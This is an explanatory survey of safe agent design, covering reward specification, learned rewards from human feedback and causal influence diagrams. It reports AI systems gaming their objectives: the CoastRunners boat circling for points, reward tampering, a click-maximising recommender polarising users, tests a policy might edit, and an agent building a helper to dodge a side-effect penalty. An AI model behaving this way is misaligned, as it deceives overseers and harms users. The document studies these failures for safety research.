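# Approaches to safe agent design: reward specification, learned preferences and causal structure

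## Agents, rewards and causal diagrams: the basic ideas

Safe agent design is the study of how to build artificial agents that pursue what their designers intend. In their introduction to causal research on AI safety, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues define an agent as a goal-directed system, one that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. Animals, companies, chess programs and programs that pick the next post in a person's feed all fit this definition.

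Designers can rarely give an agent their intention directly, so they usually give it a number to maximise. The agent can then increase the number without doing what they intended. One line of research tries to define a number that better matches the intention. Another has the agent learn the number from people's feedback and behaviour. A third studies the causal routes by which an agent can increase its number, and changes the training so that the agent is no longer rewarded for using the harmful ones. All three take their basic vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

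### States, actions and returns

The standard formalism divides the world into an agent and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe how the two interact in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives the next state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s.

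The environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP, when the next state s′ and the reward r depend on nothing except the current state and action. A single function then describes everything the environment can do:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability of next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a

The formula leaves out earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is defined rather than a claim about the world. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For a recommender, a state that held only the time of day would fail this requirement, because what a person has already read affects what they will click on next.

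One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. With a low battery the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. Recharging earns 0.

What should the robot do when the battery is low? The answer depends on how much the future counts. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (a game, a trip through a maze, a working day), usually with later rewards discounted:

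Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters, and the robot would never recharge, because waiting sometimes brings in a can and recharging never does. As γ approaches 1, recharging can become the better choice, because a robot with a full battery can search without risk, and searching finds more cans than waiting.

Reinforcement learning algorithms change the policy in the light of experience so that the expected return goes up. Almost all of them do this by estimating values. The value v(s) of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. In the simplest method, the algorithm averages the returns that followed each visit to a state, and with enough visits the average converges on the true value. Other methods exploit the fact that the value of a state depends on the values of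 the states that can come next, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

The first sum runs over actions, and the second over next states and rewards. The equation gives an early action credit for the later rewards it makes possible. For example, recharging earns no immediate reward but has a high value because the robot can collect cans afterwards. In the same way, an action that changes a person's mind today gains value if the change leads to more reward tomorrow, whether or not anyone wanted the change.

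### The intended objective and the proxy reward

The learning procedure refers to no goal beyond the reward. Sutton and Barto make this explicit in their reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They conclude that the rewards must therefore "truly indicate what we want accomplished". They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

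The intended objective is what the designers want achieved, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy reward is the hand-written or learned reward that they use in training as a substitute for that objective.

One reason to use a stand-in is that the exact reward is often too rare to learn from. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, a reward that matches the true measure of success may be 1 on success and 0 at all other times, which gives an agent that is just starting to learn almost no information. Experts therefore replace it with a denser reward, which they find by trial and error. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. According to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives no usable signal, and researchers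 commonly train agents on the game score instead. Their other reason for using a stand-in is that some objectives are hard to state precisely. For example, nobody has a formula for an appropriately polite tone.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress round the track, but the team assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored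 on average 20 percent more than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly and found a policy with a very high return. The problem came partly from the choice of reward and partly from the environment. Dharna and colleagues argue that with a slightly different layout of targets, or without the lagoon, the same reward would probably not have taught the boat to circle forever. To catch cases like this, a designer has to check both the reward function and the ways the environment lets an agent reach the reward. The same survey collects cases from recent systems built on large foundation models, so the problem is not limited to small agents in video games.

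Reward tampering is a more extreme form of reward hacking, in which the agent changes the process that computes its reward, or that process's inputs. Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. In a real machine, that is an assumption about hardware and software, and it can be false. As Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, some physical system computes the reward, and the agent's actions may be able to affect it.

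### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows the routes by which an agent's actions can affect its reward. It is a graph with no loops, in which each node is a variable. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond nodes are its utilities, the quantities whose sum it maximises, which in reinforcement learning are the rewards. Round nodes, called chance nodes, are all the other variables, such as the state of the environment or a person's opinion.

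A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Arrows into a square, usually dotted, show what information the agent has when it decides. If no dotted arrow runs from a variable to the decision, the policy cannot depend directly on that variable. Leaving out a solid arrow amounts to claiming that there is no direct influence.

Everitt and colleagues draw an MDP with a row of round nodes for the states, and a square for the action and a diamond for the reward at each time step. Solid arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to its reward. A dotted arrow runs from the current state to the current action. Arrows from earlier states to the action are unnecessary, because the Markov property makes the past irrelevant to an agent that knows how its environment works.

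Small changes to the diagram express different assumptions. If the agent does not know the reward function, the diagram gains a round node for the unknown part, with arrows to every reward. It also gains dotted arrows from past rewards to later actions, because past rewards now give the agent information about how the reward works. If the reward function can also change over time, it needs its own node at every step. If the agent's actions can affect those nodes, the diagram contains a path from action through reward function to reward, which represents reward tampering.

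To calculate anything from the graph, one also needs a function for each node that gives its value from its parents and from chance. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplies these functions for every node except the decision, which has none until someone chooses a policy. The functions allow an exact definition of an intervention. Intervening on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The usual causes of X then no longer affect it, but the variables that depend on X still respond to its new value. Observing that X equals x is different because the usual causes of X still operate, so the observation provides information about them.

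Many agents run a fixed policy after training and receive no reward, so saying that an agent has "a reason" to do something needs some care. Everitt and colleagues accept that the utility in a diagram is then a kind of fiction, but they defend it because it still helps to predict behaviour, since the agent goes on acting as if it were maximising the reward it was trained on. They concede that the approach suits some questions better than others. A diagram of a rational agent will not reveal failures caused by limited reasoning or adversarial inputs.

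### A recommender that earns reward for clicks

A system described by Everitt and colleagues can serve as an example for comparing the three approaches. It recommends posts to a user and earns reward when the user clicks. Its designers want it to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, not to feed the user polarising material so that clicks become easier to get. In the simplest version, the system chooses between a political post and an apolitical one.

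The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The user starts out neutral, and a political post polarises them before the click.

| User's opinion at the time of the click | Click rate, apolitical post | Click rate, political post |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Polarised | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The diagram has a square for the post, a round node for the user's opinion at the time of the click, and a diamond for the click. Solid arrows run from post to click, from post to opinion and from opinion to click. The post therefore affects the click along two routes, one direct and one through the user's opinion.

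An apolitical post leaves the user neutral and gets an expected 0.5 clicks. A political post first polarises the user, then gets an expected 0.8 clicks. A policy that maximises clicks therefore shows the political post, although the user originally preferred the apolitical one, by 0.5 expected clicks to 0.4.

The figure of 0.4 would never appear in the recommender's logs, because every user who has just seen a political post is polarised by the time of the click. It is the click rate of a political post under the intervention do(opinion = neutral), where the post appears but the user's opinion is held neutral. The difference between 0.4 and 0.8 is what the recommender gains by changing the user's opinion.

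Making the recommender short-sighted does not help in this case, because the user's opinion shifts before the first click, so even an agent with γ = 0 would choose the political post. A longer horizon makes the problem worse. If the polarisation lasts, ten political posts get an expected 8 clicks, compared with 5 for ten apolitical ones, and switching back to apolitical posts once the user is polarised would get only 0.2 expected clicks per post.

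Designers who write the reward down, in the tradition of Sutton and Barto, would change the recommender's reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty when a user's views become more extreme. Those who prefer to learn the reward would ask people which feeds they want, or infer it from what people do, and train the recommender on the result. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues developed the version that fits a reward model to human judgements. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed the version in which the agent remains uncertain about a reward that only the human knows. The causal approach, which Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Sebastian Farquhar and others developed at DeepMind and Oxford, would keep the reward for clicks but count only the part of a post's effect that does not come from changing the user's opinion. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*,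 Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) prefer this to a better reward because someone would otherwise have to write down which preferences a user ought to have.

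## The case for writing the reward down

A large enough written penalty can stop the recommender from polarising its users. Suppose the system loses c points for every post that leaves the user polarised. A political post then earns 0.8 − c and an apolitical one earns 0.5, so any c above 0.3 removes the incentive. If the system instead loses c only once, when the user first becomes polarised, then over ten posts the political policy earns 8 − c and the apolitical one earns 5, so c has to exceed 3. Anyone can calculate these thresholds by hand before users see any posts.

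People who favour written rewards value being able to read the reward, test it on imagined cases and correct it when it goes wrong. They also need no theory of human error. An agent that learns its reward from people's choices needs some account of how those choices relate to what people want, because people also click by mistake or out of habit. A designer who writes the reward may misjudge what she wants, but a colleague can find her mistake in the formula. The drawback is that she has to decide what counts as polarised and how bad polarisation is.

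### One number as a goal

The approach rests on the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) dates Richard Sutton's statement of it to 2004. The paper points out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Sutton and Barto are more cautious in the textbook's lecture slides, where they ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

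David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises something as simple as satiation has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and cope with other squirrels. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them and remember where they go. If this is right, designers need to write down only the goal, because a rich environment makes the abilities worth learning.

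Silver and his co-authors say the kitchen robot would need, among other abilities, the social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. The robot would then gain reward by influencing other people's behaviour, as the recommender does by influencing the user's opinion, but it could earn the same reward for cleanliness by intimidating the children. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) objects more broadly that intelligence includes weighing conflicting objectives, and that maximising one number handles such conflicts inadequately.

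The most recent statement of the case, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), concerns where the reward should come from. It contrasts two ways of judging an agent that suggests cake recipes. An expert can rate a recipe before anyone bakes it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it tasted good. They call the second kind of reward grounded because it measures a consequence of the action. Exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the tensile strength of a new material are also grounded. They argue that an agent trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, so the raters' understanding limits its performance.

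Supporters' best evidence for writing the reward down comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a formal proof system checking them instead of human raters, who could not have judged that many.

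Heart rate is harder to use as a reward than a proof is, because nobody wants an agent to maximise a single health metric at any cost. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that depends on the user's request. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would choose how to combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The network would then be adjusted in response to reports of dissatisfaction. Similarly, a factory agent told to make paperclips would have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton concede, however, that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

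The proposal loses some of the appeal of written rewards, because nobody can read a neural network line by line and feedback on satisfaction again raises the question of what people's reports mean. AlphaProof also worked on a closed problem with a precisely defined reward, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from such problems to open-ended ones.

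### What a reward can express

Whether one number can express any goal is partly a mathematical question. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task for a reward-maximising agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest step.

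One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Bob should choose each action in exactly one state. This is like a robot that passes two shelves on every round and should take a parcel from exactly one of them, no matter which. For "left shelf only" and "right shelf only" both to be optimal, taking and leaving must be equally good at each shelf. Any choice of rewards that achieves this also makes it just as good for the robot to take from both shelves or from neither.

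The failure is simple to fix. If the state records whether the robot is already carrying a parcel, the reward can be positive for the first parcel and negative for the second. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolved the example by enlarging the state in this way. The designer's problem is therefore often that the state leaves out relevant information, as with a recommender whose state holds only the time of day.

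Abel and colleagues also gave Alice a procedure for finding a reward when there is one. The value of a policy from the start state is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy can expect to visit each state:

V(π) = Σ ρ(s) r(s)

If Alice knows the environment, she knows the weights ρ, and the unknowns are the rewards r. She requires all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every other policy that differs from one of them by a single action to have a lower value. These constraints are linear, so a standard linear program can find suitable rewards, or show that none exist, in polynomial time.

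The procedure was tested on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 percent chance that any move slips sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The policies Alice considered acceptable were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent made only moves that could not end in it and relied on slips to make progress. An agent trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies. The usual reward led to slightly different behaviour even after training had converged, because it expressed a slightly different task from the one Alice meant.

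This method needs a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, and a designer who has both has little need to train an agent. It is more useful for measuring how often no reward can express a task. When the team drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with about four states and three actions, nearly every condition included some sets that no reward could express, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The team also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for a safety argument than the shelf example does, because designers rarely know every place where an agent will run.

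Bowling and colleagues asked the reverse question: what must a goal be like for the hypothesis to hold? They represent a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the preference ranks any two lotteries, if only as equal.
- Transitivity: there are no cycles.
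- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: between a best and a worst outcome, some lottery over the two is exactly as good as any outcome in the middle.

These four guarantee a utility for whole histories, but a reward computed from it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes that dependence. It requires that when the same step t comes before two different histories, the strength of the preference between them shrinks by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and never reverses. All five conditions hold if and only if some Markov reward r reproduces the preference, with

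u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t·h is the step t followed by the history h. The parcel robot breaks the fifth condition when its state omits the parcel. It should take from the second shelf if it left the first alone, but not if it took from the first, so its preference at the second shelf reverses depending on what it did at the first.

Some goals that engineers care about violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise earnings while keeping its average safety score at or above zero. Plan A earns 0.5 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 1 with a score of −1, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day between the chosen plan and a very safe plan that earns 0 and scores 1. The mix with A averages earnings of 0.25 and a score of 0.5, while the mix with B averages earnings of 0.5 and a score of 0. The company now prefers B, because that mix earns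 more and still meets the safety constraint. No single reward function can express both preferences, so the company has to decide how much earnings a point of safety is worth or use a training method that handles the constraint separately.

If an agent is averse to risk, its best action can also depend on how much reward it has already received, although adding that past reward to the state may fix the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. A modal task concerns what the agent could do, such as staying where it can still get home. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

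I take these results to leave the case for written rewards mostly intact.

Most of the failures have known repairs, and a designer can often work out in advance which goals will cause trouble. Choosing the right reward values is harder. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others as saying that it is challenging to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

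### Adding hints without changing the goal

Exact rewards are often too rare to learn from, so designers add hints, which is called reward shaping. These hints can backfire, as in a 1998 case where Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of hint that cannot do this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward:

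F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Add up these bonuses over an episode of T steps, discounting each one as usual:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first remaining term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

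A loop between two states, A and B, shows how this differs from an ordinary bonus. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, and the lap adds up to zero. With a plain bonus of 5 for each arrival at B, an agent that circles forever collects 5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + …, or about 26.3 in total.

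Suppose the agent can also finish the task from B, for a reward of 10. With the plain bonus, finishing is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is less than circling is worth, so the agent prefers to circle, as the boat in CoastRunners did. With the potentials, finishing is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9 and circling is worth 0, so the agent prefers to finish.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who does not know the environment has no other safe choice. However, the guarantee covers only the best policy, which a limited training run may not find. It also preserves the original reward's best policy even if that reward was a poor one. Someone still has to choose the potentials, which Urgun and Gungor (2026) describe in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* as a practical burden in environments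 where several agents interact.

### Penalties for side effects

Shaping does not discourage the agent from scuffing the wall, because the original reward omits that damage. No one can list every object an agent should not damage, so some researchers have tried to write one general penalty for side effects.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. The idea is that breaking a vase is bad because it closes off every future in which the vase is whole. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. The penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline state b:

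d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum is over all N states y and counts only losses. The agent's training reward is its task reward minus a multiple of d.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline, b. If b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. It might keep a diner from eating sushi on a conveyor belt because the sushi was there at the start. If b is the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

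Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. But an agent that places a vase on the belt receives no penalty at that moment, because it could still take the vase off. It also receives no penalty when the vase falls a few steps later, because by then the vase would have fallen even if the agent did nothing. To penalize the agent for placing the vase there, the method has to simulate inaction forward from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing. The stepwise comparison also removes a reason for the agent to clean up its own earlier mess.

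Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in *Conservative Agency* (2020), avoids the sum over all states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do at each. Its penalty for an action a is the total change in those prospects, compared with doing nothing (∅):

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

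Here Qᵢ is the return the agent could go on to get under the i-th auxiliary reward. The absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses, which also discourages an agent from acquiring power it does not need. In small grid worlds, random auxiliary rewards were enough to stop an agent from irreversibly pushing a box into a corner.

Both penalties need a weight high enough to deter damage but low enough that the agent still acts. Both also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car on a motorway. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong described a loophole in which an agent could build a second agent to do the work while keeping its own abilities close to the baseline. For the recommender, a penalty on hard-to-reverse changes would count against polarising a user only if the state includes the user's opinion.

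### Written rewards in current practice

Written rewards now have a new use in training language models. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, such as a test suite or a proof checker. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical design. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set format so that a program can extract it and compare it with the known solution. For code, a compiler runs the answer against test cases. Another reward covers the format itself. The team avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because they found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

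A checker has to accept 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and the policy must not be able to edit the tests. Rewarding each test passed gives a denser signal than rewarding only a full pass, but it also rewards programs that handle only the easy cases. Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof fits its formal statement, not that the statement captures the question someone asked.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call these signals narrow in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound derivation. A later section covers how such gaps affect training.

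Many tasks have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, includes a simple version of the score:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Each cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. For a question about chest pain, the weights might be 5 for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A plainly worded answer that asks about other symptoms but never mentions emergency care then scores 0.5. A doctor who thinks that score is too high can see why and raise the weight for emergency care. The doctor can't as easily inspect the model used to check whether an answer "asks about other symptoms".

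Principles are more general still. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English. A language model read pairs of answers and judged which better fitted a principle drawn from the list. The team trained a preference model on these judgements and human judgements of helpfulness, then used it to train the policy. Anyone can read and amend the principles, but they affect the reward only through two learned models. As Wang and colleagues observe, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

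Language models can also draft the reward as code. Urgun and Gungor tested this on Overcooked-AI, a game in which agents must coordinate in a kitchen to prepare and deliver food. A language model proposed several reward programs at a time, and an automatic filter rejected any with unbounded or random outputs. For each remaining program, agents trained from scratch on its reward plus the game's own sparse reward. The system chose the best program by the sparse reward alone, so programs gained no advantage by giving larger rewards.

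In all four kitchen layouts, the agents earned higher task returns and made more deliveries than with the game's default reward. The gains were largest where the agents got in each other's way. The drafted programs need not take the potential-based form, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee does not apply. The protection comes instead from measuring each program against the real task, which is easy when the task is to deliver as many dishes as possible.

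## The case for learning a reward from human feedback

In a kitchen game, designers can check a drafted reward against the number of dishes delivered, but nobody has a comparable measure for a robot that scrambles real eggs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling eggs as an example of a task with no obvious reward. The formula would have to work on the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one would often produce a robot that scores well but cooks badly. Yet almost anyone can say which of two plates of eggs they would rather eat.

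The case for learned rewards is that people can recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. Someone who cannot define a good news feed can still say which of two feeds she prefers. Given enough of these judgements, a neural network can learn to predict them, and designers can use its predictions as the reward.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people manage to learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning already copes with concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. The second is that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every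 point in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed route is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, although Leike and colleagues expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In the oldest version of the idea, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes an expert and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a given reward. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

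Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let a* be the expert's action in state s. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ p(s′ | s, a*) v(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the value of the next state under the expert's policy, calculated with the candidate reward. Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from Bellman optimality. The reward for being in s is the same for every action, so it cancels when actions are compared, and only the states that follow can make one action better than another.

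Too many rewards pass this test. If every state earns the same reward, every state has the same value, so the two sides are equal no matter what the expert does. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits a careful driver and a reckless one equally well.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews several ways to choose among the rewards that fit an expert's behavior. Maximum-margin methods pick the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, while Bayesian methods assign a probability to each candidate reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify the trade-offs between goals. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy that matches the expert's average feature values will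 do as well as the expert even if nobody finds the right weights. For example, if an expert driver averages one hard brake and two lane changes per trip, and those are the only features that matter, any policy with the same averages earns the same return.

The maximum-entropy method, published by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, allows for an expert who makes mistakes. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so worse trajectories are less likely but still possible.

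All these methods need someone who can demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues note that this rules out robots that have many joints and non-human bodies. Leike and colleagues add that the demonstrator must already know roughly the best behaviour, so the agent usually does not become much better than the demonstrator.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. To turn the comparisons into a reward, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It has the same form as the maximum-entropy assumption with only two options:

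P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any difference in reward into a probability. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose a reward model gives a balanced news feed a reward of 2 and a polarising one a reward of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the balanced feed with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, because the difference between them is still 1. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states that comparisons identify a reward only up to an additive constant. A reward of 2 therefore shows only that the feed is better than one with a reward of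 1, not whether it is good.

To fit the model, the designers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the rater picks the balanced feed, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and if she picks the polarising one, it is about 1.31. Over many raters, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If 73 out of 100 raters choose the balanced feed, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1, and if 90 do, about 2.2. The designers can thus estimate how much better one feed is from how consistently people choose it.

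In the 2017 experiments, the rater watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. She could choose one, call them equally good or say that she could not compare them. The agent practised on the current reward model while the system sent the rater new pairs of clips and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The team trained several copies of the reward model and asked about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater would answer at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

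| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but failed to beat the first level of Qbert |
| One-legged robot does backflips | 900 | Learned to flip repeatedly and land upright |
| Two-legged robot runs on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
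| Racing car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of each episode |

The backflip is the best evidence for the approach, because the team had no obvious way to write a reward for it, and the comparisons took less than an hour. Human judgements sometimes worked better than labels computed from the true reward. On one robotics task, raters were asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the hand-written bonus for standing upright. The raters were in effect shaping the reward, though without the guarantee, which potential-based shaping gives, that the optimal policy stays the same.

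The evidence is limited because each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the three new behaviours. But the team estimated that 5,000 labels cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents sometimes learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. With feedback throughout training, raters can see such behaviour and rate it lower.

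Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose keeping them, because someone who cannot choose between a faster trip and a safer one has shown where two objectives conflict. Their model learns a separate reward for each objective. But they prove that no model with the properties they want can have a convex loss, which makes fitting harder.

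### Reward modelling as a research agenda

Leike and colleagues built a broader agenda on these experiments. In their approach, a reward model learns from the user what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The user needs to judge only the result, without knowing which earlier actions led to it. Researchers can also check the reward model separately from the policy, so when an agent misbehaves, they can find out whether it learned the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly.

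This arrangement partly answers Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement. A rater who watches a robot fall over is judging a consequence, as is someone who rates a cake after eating it. The objection applies more strongly when raters score a written plan that nobody has carried out.

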